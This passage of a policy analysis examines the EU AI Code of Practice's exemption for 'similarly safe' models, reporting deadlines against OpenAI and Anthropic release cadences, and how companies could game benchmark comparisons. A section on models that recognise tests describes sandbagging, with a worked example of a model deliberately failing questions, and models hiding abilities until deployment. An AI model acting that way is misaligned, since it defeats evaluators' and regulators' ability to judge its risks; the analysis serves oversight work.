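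The text requires the model's capabilities to be "inferior", so a model that only equals the downloadable one is not exempt. It does not specify whether the model must be worse overall or at everything. If a company's model is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, a criminal would still have good reason to steal it. Given the purpose of the rule, the model should be inferior in every capability that matters for systemic risk.

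Article 55 of the Act has no such exemption, so a Signatory that relies on the one in Commitment 6 must still protect its model adequately against cyberattack. Fairly modest measures may be adequate for a model that nobody has much reason to steal.

### When a reference model loses its standing

A model stops counting as a safe reference model when it no longer meets the conditions, most likely because new evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable. The Signatory then has six months to address each later model that relied on it. The Signatory must either find another safe reference model and show that the later model is similarly safe, or treat the later model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the work it had skipped, including any outside testing.

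A model can still serve as a reference model after a serious incident. Suppose OpenAI had used the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reference model. Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been a reason to reassess it. But the break-in began in an internal evaluation, and the public version had its own safeguards, so its risks might still have been acceptable.

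The chapter does not specify whether the six months start when the grounds for doubt arise or when the company accepts that they exist. But the text refers to when the model "loses this status", which does not depend on the company's opinion. A company that spends two months debating the evidence should therefore not expect two extra months.

The six months also apply only when the problem lies with the reference model. If the company upgrades the later model so that it no longer qualifies as similarly safe, the chapter provides no repair period. If the upgrade is material, the full assessment before its release must include outside evaluators for any risk on which the model no longer qualifies.

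### A case with three dependent models

Suppose a company launches model A in January 2027 after a full assessment with outside evaluators. By June it has launched three more models, B, C and D, and treated each as similarly safe to A for cyber offence. B is small and much weaker than A. C, a coding model, matches A on hacking tests, and D scores a little lower. No outside evaluator has tested B, C or D for this risk.

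On Wednesday 1 September 2027, the company learns that criminals have used A to break into hundreds of businesses. The criminals found a reliable way around the filter that was central to the company's case for accepting the risk, so A can no longer serve as a safe reference model.

The company must send the AI Office a first incident report on A within five days, by Monday 6 September. It must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also restrict or withdraw A if it cannot quickly make the risk acceptable again.

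The company has until 1 March 2028 to repair the status of B, C and D, but it must act on them sooner. The chapter's definition of a "similar model" expressly includes safe reference models, so the incident with A is also a ground for updating the reports on the other three. Those updates will probably be due within weeks, and the company should first try the criminals' method on all three. If it works on C and D, the company must fix their filters or restrict access to them at once.

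It is uncertain whether the updated reports must already include outside testing. The full assessment behind an update normally includes it, but the six-month rule deals specifically with models in this position, so the company can probably send the updates first and add the outside results later.

The company would do best to start outside testing with C, the strongest of the three at hacking. A public call for evaluators and the tests might each take 20 business days, or about eight weeks in total, plus time for contracts and analysis. If the company then finds C's risks acceptable and the AI Office receives the updated report, C can become the new reference model. B and D score lower, so they could then qualify as similarly safe to C if their safeguards are as good as C's, and the company would need outside testing only for C.

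If the company had also relied on A for biological risk, it would probably need a new reference model for that too, since one unacceptable risk seems to disqualify a model as a reference for every risk. C might not be suitable, because a coding model can be the best of the three at hacking and the weakest at biology. D might then score too high on biology to qualify as similarly safe to C.

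## How the deadlines fit the pace of model releases

Since August 2025, OpenAI has released its strongest model yet about every eight weeks. At that pace, the next model can come out before the AI Office has had much time to review the report on the last one, and outside testers may have only a few weeks with each model.

### How often new models arrive

The table lists OpenAI's leading model at each point, using dates from endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks software releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have the same dates for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* has GPT-6.2 Astra one day later. The last column is based on the assumption that each model needed its own first report and that OpenAI used the full delay of 15 business days, which is 21 calendar days if there are no public holidays.

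| Model | Released | Days until the next | Share of that time before a delayed full report was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 29 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 56 | 38% |
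| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 75 | 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | – | – |

The median interval is 56 days. It rises to 75 days without GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a doubtful entry because OpenAI presented it mainly as a coding model.

These are the dates the models became generally available to developers. Some customers had access earlier. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra went first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. A commercial preview in the EU would have brought the safety report's due date forward.

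OpenAI also releases many smaller and more specialised models. If every text or coding model with a version number is counted, OpenAI released models on 20 different days in the same period.

| | Leading models only | All numbered text and coding models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of intervals | 8 | 19 |
| Median interval | 56 days | 22 days |
| Shorter than six months | 8 | 19 |
| Shorter than two months | 5 | 18 |
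| Shorter than 15 business days | 0 | 9 |

The right-hand column overstates the number of reports, because some of these releases are versions of the same model and some of the small ones may fall below the threshold for systemic risk.

Anthropic released models at a similar pace in the summer of 2026. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to the website jc-aiwiki, published its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July, and launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps are 45 and 39 days. But Opus 5 was not stronger overall than Fable 5, so 84 days passed between one top model and the next. Three dates are too few for a useful median, and neither count includes Google.

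### What the delay and the six-month update mean at this pace

If OpenAI had used the full delay for every leading model, the AI Office could have lacked a full report on the current leading model for 168 of the 467 days (36%) between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The public record does not show whether OpenAI ever used the delay.

The share could be higher for upgrades of an existing model. An updated report is due within five business days of confirmation, and on one reading the delay of 15 business days can be added to that. Suppose OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a material upgrade and confirmed the updated report on release day, 5 February 2026. The full update could then have arrived on 5 March, the day GPT-5.4 came out.

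Reporting periods can also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. If each model had needed a full report and OpenAI had used every permitted delay, the reports would have been due on 24 September, 13 October and 20 October. The AI Office would have received the full report on GPT-6 Sol two weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol came out.

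The six-month update would rarely apply if each leading model counted as a new one. Each led for less than four months, and a model that has clearly fallen behind its successors no longer needs the update.

The result changes if GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.6 Sol all shared one base, because the Commission would then treat them as one model. That model would have been OpenAI's top model for 392 days. If OpenAI submitted the first report on 7 August 2025 and judged every later change immaterial, updates would have been due by 7 February and 7 August 2026. OpenAI could have skipped the August update, because GPT-6 Astra was released 27 days later and the Code makes an exception when a more capable model is less than a month away. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.3-Codex combined the Codex and GPT-5 "training stacks", but this does not establish which releases shared a base.

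Even the February update would have been unnecessary if a few of the upgrades had been material. For example, if OpenAI had sent full updates with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, no gap between reports would have exceeded 133 days. At this pace of releases, the six-month rule matters mainly as a check on a company that keeps calling its upgrades immaterial.

Each report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. OpenAI has typically released about three new leading models in that time. A detailed plan could therefore give officials useful notice of upgrades whose own reports will arrive only at launch or later, although Signatories may change their plans.

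### How long outside testing takes

Samwald and colleagues suggest 20 business days for most tests, which covers designing or adapting them, fixing faults, running them and analysing the results. If a company first holds a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, the whole process takes 40 business days, or eight weeks.

Eight weeks is 56 days, the same as the median interval between OpenAI's leading models. At that interval, a company that opened its call on the day it launched one model would finish testing the next on its planned release day. In three of the eight intervals, it would finish after the release, even if contracts and writing the report took no time.

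Few large developers should need to work this way, because the Code does not require a public call for evaluators before every release. A company that already has evaluators needs only the 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, for testing, and different teams can test different risks at the same time. The shortest interval between OpenAI's leading models was also 28 days, so the tests fit into every interval, though they would take up all of the shortest one.

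For smaller releases, work on one model has to overlap with work on the previous one. If outside evaluators had needed 20 business days with GPT-6.1 Sol, they would have had to start by 1 September 2026, three weeks before GPT-6 Sol came out. Starting that early is possible only if the company knows well in advance what it will release and has a testable copy ready.

Testing every release would also take a lot of evaluators' time. OpenAI released leading models eight times in the roughly 333 working days after GPT-5. At 20 working days per release, one team testing for a single risk would be busy for 160 days, or 48% of the time. Covering all 19 release dates in that period would take the team 380 days, more than were available. Other developers need the same evaluators, so companies have a practical reason to focus outside testing on models that could add to the risk.

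Findings from tests after launch can come out after a newer model has replaced the one tested. Suppose an outside evaluator gets access on launch day, tests for 20 business days and then waits another 30, the longest a company can normally delay publication. The findings would appear ten weeks after launch. In five of the eight intervals, OpenAI had already released a stronger model by then. The findings could still matter for the new model, particularly if it has the same base or safeguards, but they would come too late to help most people decide whether to use the old one.

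### How a company can save time

The simplest solution is for developers to keep standing contracts with several evaluators for each major risk. Both sides can then agree on security, confidentiality and payment once, and the evaluators can start work when a new model is ready. But an evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income may no longer count as independent under the Code.

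Evaluators can also start on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends. Testing early leaves time to fix problems, such as the weak refusals SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the evaluators then have to test the changed model again. Checkpoint results are therefore most useful if the company reserves time to repeat the tests that later training could affect.

Reusing earlier results saves the most time on upgrades, since a model with a new base needs new tests.

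Anthropic took a related approach to safeguards when it launched Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered queries on some risky topics in Fable's place. Relying on an older model with known risks can make this part of a safety case easier to support. The company still has to test what the new model could do if someone bypassed the rerouting.

Claiming that a model is similarly safe or safer removes the need for outside testing, but the claim will rarely help with a new leading model, which a company usually releases because it is more capable. The claim suits cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna better. Even then, the delay allowed for full reports can prevent a company from using it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's full report had arrived on the last permitted day, 24 September, Astra could not have served as the reference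 model for their release.

The Code allows other solutions. Signatories recognise the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and a provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for advancing the state of the art. For example, several developers could pay for a shared set of biological tests that evaluators keep ready to run. A company using a faster method would still have to show the AI Office that it is just as effective.

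### What companies do with point releases

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety documents for some point releases, but these documents do not show how either company decides when an upgrade needs a new full assessment under the Code.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The announcement says the framework covers model reporting and framework updates, but gives no threshold for repeating an assessment. The website Tech Jacks Solutions cites press reports that the framework commits OpenAI to publishing a Model Report every six months for its most capable models, but says it could not confirm this in the document. If the press reports are right, this commitment goes beyond the Code, which requires regular updates to the AI Office but does not require them to be public.

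OpenAI described its approach in more detail in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The company says it tests models extensively before release, brings in outside experts and publishes system cards with "major releases". The document does not define a major release, say how many Model Reports OpenAI has filed or mention the "similarly safe" provision.

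OpenAI also changes its models without giving them new version numbers. Its release notes list updates to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Few people would expect a full risk assessment for a change of style, but some small changes affect things the Code treats as relevant to risk. On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some requests. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake, and corrected this on 4 February.

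That mistake gave the model less computing power, so it probably made the model no more dangerous. A mistake that gave it more could have increased its abilities for more than three weeks without anyone deciding to. Automated checks on a model's settings would be more useful here than another long report.

In an earlier case, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected more content flags. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. A seemingly minor update can therefore have unexpected effects, and monitoring can allow a company to reverse it faster than it could complete a full assessment.

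Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says in its executive summary that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic made these judgments as part of an evaluation under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and they are not evidence that it claimed "similarly safe" status under the Code.

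Anthropic also published a separate system card for the 5.1 release, in which it reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. The ".1" in the name is therefore a poor guide to the risk. If Mythos 5 had been the reference model, Anthropic would have had to show that any improvement was too small to increase the cyber risk materially.

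### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's AI Security Institute

Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before releasing it, although it gave access to similar organisations in the United States, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

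Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. This does not directly explain why AISI could not test the model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and other companies.

US policy is a plausible explanation. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Kelly reports fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. But neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly confirmed that this was the reason.

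Nothing in these reports connects the decision to the EU Code. The Code does not apply in Britain, and it encourages outside testing. If Mythos 5.1 was available only in the United States, Anthropic had not yet placed it on the EU market, so the Code's requirement for outside testing before that step did not yet apply. The Code also does not require companies to use AISI when other qualified evaluators are available.

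*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company, Anthropic's second such decision within a month. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so OpenAI had not ended its cooperation for good.

A developer can therefore lose access to an evaluator, or an evaluator can lose access to a model, for reasons unrelated to how long testing takes. This matters for the Code because outside evaluators should be able to study the version with the fewest safeguards. If a company sells a protected version in Europe but is allowed to share the less protected one only with American organisations, it will need qualified evaluators in the United States. Contracts with evaluators in more than one country would make a delay less likely.

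The US government's plans could take longer than anything in the Code. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes a June 2026 executive order for a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government 30 days before wider release. OpenAI executives said at the time that no such process existed yet, although the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Srivastava, writing for Reuters, relays a report that companies could share models up to 90 days before launch.

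A 30-day review would be long enough for the Code's 20 business days of outside testing, if both could happen at once. A 90-day review would be longer than seven of the eight intervals between releases of OpenAI's leading models. Companies would then have to start reviewing one model before releasing the previous one, or release models less often.

### Whether the process is too slow or too loose

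In its July statement, OpenAI asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to change with the technology. It does not complain about any particular deadline, and it says it contributed to the Code and endorsed it. The statement is therefore a general warning about burden, not evidence that the reporting periods are unworkable.

The release dates support a more specific complaint. A company like OpenAI may have to consider 20 times in 15 months whether a release needs a new report or an update, and each material upgrade has to wait for a full assessment. A delay of a few weeks matters commercially. Constellation Research wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals and of developers of openly available models.

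But the Code causes little of this delay directly. It has no approval stage, it lets companies send full reports after launch, and it does not require them to repeat work that still holds. Careful testing takes the most time, and a responsible developer of a dangerous model should do that anyway. The complaint is strongest for frequent upgrades that are large enough to need a new assessment but add little risk.

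Critics object that even a company that follows the Code reveals too little. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) considers the safety chapter far more rigorous than industry practice at the time, but says that the limited duty to publish summaries significantly reduces public scrutiny. Fast releases make this worse because outsiders have less time to study each model themselves.

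Others question whether periodic reports can keep up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption fails. The paper's listed contributors include Bengio, Anderljung and Reuel, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

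The Code already has part of this system. Each Model Report lists the conditions under which its justification would fail, but no finding lapses automatically. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and review major releases and incidents as they happen. The auditors would use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its API.

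This division of work would address some of the concerns on both sides. Companies would not have to describe the same governance arrangements for every release, and an auditor could learn about a change like the one to GPT-5.2's thinking time within hours. But auditors would need much deeper access to companies than most have today, and Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges.

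The AI Office would also be short of time. If 5 to 15 providers, the number the Code's drafters had in mind, each released leading models as often as OpenAI does, the Office would receive about 31 to 94 full reports or updates a year. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters ask the Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Guidance on which upgrades are material would be especially useful, because it would spare companies some unnecessary assessments and let officials focus on the releases most likely to change the risk.

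## How the comparison could be abused and what guards against it

A company can skip outside testing, which usually takes about four weeks, for any risk on which its new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one. A company that releases models every few weeks therefore has a strong incentive to claim this status, even on weak evidence. No company is publicly known to have abused the rule, but the claims appear only in confidential Model Reports, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

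### The case for the rule

Qualified evaluators are scarce. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies typically give them limited model access, technical information and time. Better access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss and reduce false alarms, but it could strain the companies' capacity. A company that has to host outside teams for every small model will probably give each team less access. At OpenAI's recent pace, one team could not test every numbered release for even one risk.

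The rule also limits the possible harm, because a clearly stronger model cannot qualify as similarly safe. If the reference model is still on sale, a criminal gains little from a new model that is no better at anything dangerous and has equally good safeguards.

Showing that one model is no more dangerous than another is also easier than showing that either is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking a model's capabilities to them. METR likewise warns that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm. A company can show that a new model is weaker than an old one in every relevant way without solving these problems. But if the new model is slightly more capable, the company needs at least a partial solution to argue that the difference is immaterial.

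Finally, the rule gives companies a reason to put good safeguards on their smaller, cheaper models. Such a model qualifies as similarly safe only if its safeguards are about as good as the reference model's, so a company that wants to avoid outside testing may have to pay for better filters.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose a company's fully assessed model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, and each later release scores two points more than the last. The company treats a rise of up to three points as immaterial.

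| Release | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | – | – |
| First | 62% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 64% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 66% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 68% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 70% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Sixth | 72% | 2 points | 12 points |

All six releases pass if each can become the reference model for the next, but if the original model remains the reference, the second release already fails.

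A 12-point rise can more than double a model's chance of completing an attack. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the benchmark score is the model's chance of completing each one. The original model then completes 8% of attacks, the first release 9% and the sixth 19%, even though no single release looks alarming.

Whether a company may chain comparisons in this way depends on what counts as a full assessment. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a model launched after the chapter's publication can be a reference model only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A similarly safe model has usually been assessed without outside evaluators, and the company may have reduced other parts of the assessment too.

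A company could argue that it has completed the full assessment process for a similarly safe model even if it used the exception for such models. Measure 1.2 requires the full process before every launch and has no such exception. The exception is in Appendix 3.5, the part of the process that deals with outside evaluators, so on this reading a company that uses it has still done everything the process requires for that model. Otherwise, launching any similarly safe model would breach Measure 1.2.

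The end of Appendix 2.2, however, suggests that models relying on a reference model need not have completed the full assessment. If the reference model stops qualifying as one, the company may have to treat those models as subject to the whole chapter, which includes completing "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. That requirement would be unnecessary if the models had already completed the assessment.

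The second reading is better because an exemption can excuse a company from running a test before launch, but it doesn't mean that anyone has run the test. The chapter's recital on interpretation also supports this reading, since unlimited chaining would let a risk grow over many releases without any outside check. But the text does not expressly forbid chaining, and the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on Appendix 2.

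Even on the stricter reading, a company can keep improving its models. It can put the second release through a full assessment with outside evaluators and use that release as the new reference model once the AI Office has the report. In the example, the score would still reach 72%, but three of the six releases (the second, fourth and sixth) would need outside testing.

If the AI Office did allow chaining, three other rules would slow the drift. The first requires the company to leave a safety margin for measurement error. Suppose it has to show with 95% confidence that the true rise is below three points, using about 1,450 separate questions for each model. A model that is truly two points better would pass only about 14% of the time. Six such releases could all pass only through extraordinary luck or poor testing.

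The second safeguard is the acceptance decision, which requires each release to meet the company's own risk limits, however it compares with the previous one. If the next risk tier starts at 75% and the company has promised to stay five points below it, the sixth release breaks that promise. But by then the score has already risen ten points without outside testing.

The third safeguard is Measure 7.1, which requires the company to describe how each model differs from others it has put on the market. An official who reads the six reports together should notice the trend. The AI Office could make this easier by asking for a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested, as well as with the reference model.

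### Models from before July 2025

Reference models from before 10 July 2025 need no assessment or Model Report, and this exception covers some powerful models. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time.

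Without this exception, there would have been no reference models at first, because no model could have completed an assessment under the Code before the Code existed. The older models' long public use also provides some evidence about their safety.

That evidence is much more useful for judging common harms than rare disasters. If people used a model for fraud every week, its developer would probably find out. But a year and a half without a biological attack is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of up to two attacks a year. So a clean record cannot replace an assessment of whether the model could help someone carry out such an attack.

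These models also carried risks. According to METR's template for company Frameworks, Anthropic concluded as a precaution that Claude Opus 4 might have reached its threshold for biological risk, and added safeguards. If Anthropic used Opus 4 as a reference model for biological risk, a new model with similar knowledge would need safeguards about as good.

The exception hardly matters for the leading models of late 2026, because they are far more capable than any model from before July 2025. It may not help many cheap models either. OpenAI's Luna, for example, is rated High for cyber and biological risk, and a company would find it hard to show that a model like that had gained nothing important over one from early 2025.

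The exception could still help a company that is well behind the leaders or has modified an old open model. It could also be useful for assessing the risk of harmful manipulation, because progress there is harder to measure than in hacking or biology.

Its importance should decline further after 2 August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends. A Signatory that still sells an old model will then need to have assessed it. If the Signatory finds the risks unacceptable, the model can no longer serve as a reference.

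A withdrawn model may avoid this check. The text requires only that the model "has been placed on the market" at some point, so a company could keep comparing new models with one that is no longer available. This weakens the argument that a similarly safe model adds little danger, because criminals can no longer use the old model and an equally dangerous new one would bring the risk back.

Better testing methods can also raise the old model's risk score, which makes the comparison easier for a new model to pass. Suppose a withdrawn model scored 50% with 2025 tools but scores 58% with 2026 tools. A new model that scores 57% would pass the benchmark comparison, even though customers may never have got more than 50% from the old one. The company should test both models with current methods, because the chapter requires state-of-the-art testing. But officials could reasonably ask for the old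 score too, and for an explanation of why the right standard is the risk from a withdrawn model, which nobody now faces.

### Choosing and scoring the benchmarks

Companies normally want their new models to score well, but a company that wants to claim similar safety has an incentive for the new model to score low and the reference model to score high. It can influence both scores without falsifying anything.

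One way to abuse the comparison is to choose convenient benchmarks. Suppose a new model is really two points better than the reference model on each of ten tests, and each test has 200 questions. By chance, the new model will score no higher than the reference model on about three of the ten. A company could present those three and call the other seven irrelevant.

The chapter makes this difficult if the company has already run the tests. The new model must pass *all* the relevant benchmarks, and the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The company must also keep detailed records of its evaluations. Leaving out seven bad results would therefore be a clear breach.

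Skipping a test is easier than hiding its results, and a company might know from an early version of the model which benchmarks the model was likely to fail. The requirement for "state-of-the-art" tests provides some protection, but the company first chooses which tests to run. Officials may also struggle to tell whether its choice is unusual, since GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. A short list of benchmarks that every company had to include would also help, as long as the AI Office replaced them when they became too easy.

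For some risks, there may be too few good tests to choose from. METR's template, last updated in August 2025, gives ten example evaluations for loss of control but only two for harmful manipulation, both about persuasion. It leaves the risk tier for manipulation blank for companies to fill in. A model could pass both persuasion tests, and the company would still know little about how it might manipulate someone over weeks of conversation.

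Benchmarks that have become too easy are another problem. A perfect score for the reference model makes a test useless for the comparison, as with GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, but a test can hide improvement well before scores reach that level. Under a common statistical model of test results, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 96% to only 98.5%, which is within a three-point tolerance.

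The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, so a nearly saturated benchmark should not qualify. A company can also reduce the problem by using tests on which the reference model scores near the middle. It should also be careful with very hard tests, because if both models score zero, the result suggests that neither can do the task yet but doesn't show which is closer.

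How a company counts refusals can change the result, even if it runs the right tests. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. For a single model, this is cautious because it assumes the model could have completed the task it refused. In a comparison, it can have the opposite effect, as in this invented example.

| | Reference model | New model |
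|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 60% |
| Refusals | 15% | 2% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 65% | 62% |
| Score without the refused questions | 59% | 61% |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 50% | 60% |

The new model gives more correct answers and refuses less often than the reference model, so it is probably more dangerous. But if refusals count as successes, it scores three points lower. If the company leaves out the refused questions, the new model scores about two points higher, which the company might call negligible. Only counting refusals as failures shows a clear increase, and that method would be misleading in other cases, because a capable new model that refused most questions would look weak.

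The company can avoid the problem by measuring ability with both models' safeguards off, using versions that rarely refuse.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends, or it may hide a dangerous ability by giving wrong answers on purpose (sandbagging).

Suppose a new model can answer 70% of the questions on a biology test, and the reference model scores 60%. The new model recognises 30% of the questions as part of a safety test and deliberately gets half of those wrong. Its score falls to 59.5%, just below the reference model's. The company might then decide it doesn't need outside evaluators for biological risk, even though those evaluators might have discovered the deception.

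In 2025, Siméon Campos warned in *The EU Code of Practice* that models' awareness of their situation could drastically undermine the value of evaluations in the coming years. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than earlier models did.

The chapter requires evaluation teams to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging. It also lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. If the new model is much better at this than the reference model, that is a known difference, and the company has to explain why it could not materially increase the risk.

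One method the chapter suggests is to fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers to some of the questions, then test it on the rest. A model that lacks the knowledge should improve only a little after brief training, while one that was holding back may improve sharply. The method can fail, especially if the training teaches the model something new or does not stop it from holding back.

Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less reliable. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI still released the model, relying mainly on its underlying alignment as a safeguard, but said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

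If a company compares a new model with a reference model whose reasoning is already hard to monitor, the new one may seem no worse. The comparison would show that monitoring had not deteriorated further, but not that it was good enough to begin with.

A model's ability to recognize tests matters most for loss of control. METR's template includes a scenario in which a model conceals its abilities during evaluation until it is in use without adequate safeguards. If this scenario is realistic for the new model but was not for the reference model, the new model fails the condition on materially different scenarios. For the other risks, a company should not rely on equal scores until it has checked whether either model deliberately underperformed. It might, for example, compare the new model's test results with its performance for trusted users doing ordinary work.

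None of these checks can prove that a model is not hiding something, so the duty to leave a wide safety margin should matter more as models get better at recognising tests. Light-weight benchmarks may eventually not be enough to support the claim that a highly capable model is similarly safe.

### A claim that only the AI Office reads

The company that benefits from the comparison also carries it out. It selects the reference model and the benchmarks, runs the tests and decides whether any increase is material. Outside evaluation was meant to address concerns about companies "grading their own homework", as AI Frontiers puts it. But a model that is similarly safe for every risk needs neither an outside evaluator nor a published summary.

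ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the exemption from outside testing "problematic" because even models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that took part in consultations on the chapter.

This criticism is partly right. Two almost identical models can pose very different risks if one is available only to office workers and the other can control industrial equipment. But a company must do more than "declare" its model similar, to use ALLAI's word. It must look for new risk scenarios, consider what tools and access the model has, and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. A different use that could foreseeably lead to greater harm should therefore disqualify the model.

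The chapter's examples of relevant differences include architecture, capabilities and safeguards, but it does not expressly mention how a company deploys the model. METR's template adds "deployment differences" to the list, and a company that adopted this wording would largely answer ALLAI's objection.

In other respects, the template is looser than the Code. Under the Code, a model cannot serve as a reference if a company has any other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The template mentions only grounds from post-release monitoring or incident reports, so it might not cover a new academic study. It also allows "lighter-touch evaluations" and simpler reporting for a qualifying model, although the Code requires rigorous benchmarks and an additional justification in the report. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code. A company that copied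 it without checking could apply too easy a test without intending to abuse the rule.

The AI Office is the main safeguard. Besides reading the justification, it can ask for a larger random sample of the model's answers from any relevant evaluation, or run its own tests on the model, so a company that made a dishonest claim would be taking a considerable risk.

A weak claim made in good faith is harder to deal with. Martino Lena notes that the Code leaves companies discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. Two companies could both call a three-point rise minor, one after careful analysis and the other because three seems small. If both reports are brief, officials may not be able to tell which company did the analysis without asking for more information.

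Whether officials ask depends partly on their time and expertise. In their July 2025 statement, the drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team that implements the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following the latest developments in AI and considering what they meant for its work. Officials need someone in that job to know when a benchmark has become too easy or a new method has revealed hidden abilities.

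It would be sensible for the executive who monitors a company's risk management to approve every claim of similar safety, though the chapter does not require this. Under Measure 8.1, a company can show that it has allocated responsibility properly partly by giving that monitoring role to an executive who does not run research or product development. Such an executive still works for the company, but is more likely to question a convenient result because they have no launch date to meet.

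Campos sees another safeguard in the Code's structure. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable, which makes it harder for a company to exploit the wording of one provision. That should help the AI Office win a dispute over a chain of comparisons or a selective set of benchmarks, but it does not help the Office detect these practices.

Skipping outside evaluation may sometimes make little difference, because the evaluation might have been superficial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the Code sets high-level expectations for evaluators' access but does not clarify what they mean in practice. A team with two weeks and a heavily protected version of the model might not have found much. But an outside team can choose tests that the company would not have, which is valuable when the choice of tests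 determines the result.

Without revealing trade secrets, a company could publish one line for each claim that a model is "similarly safe", naming the new model, the reference model and the risk. Outside researchers could then look for dangerous differences between the two models, and anyone could see whether the company was using each new model as the reference for the next.

### Releases justified by a competitor's unsafe model

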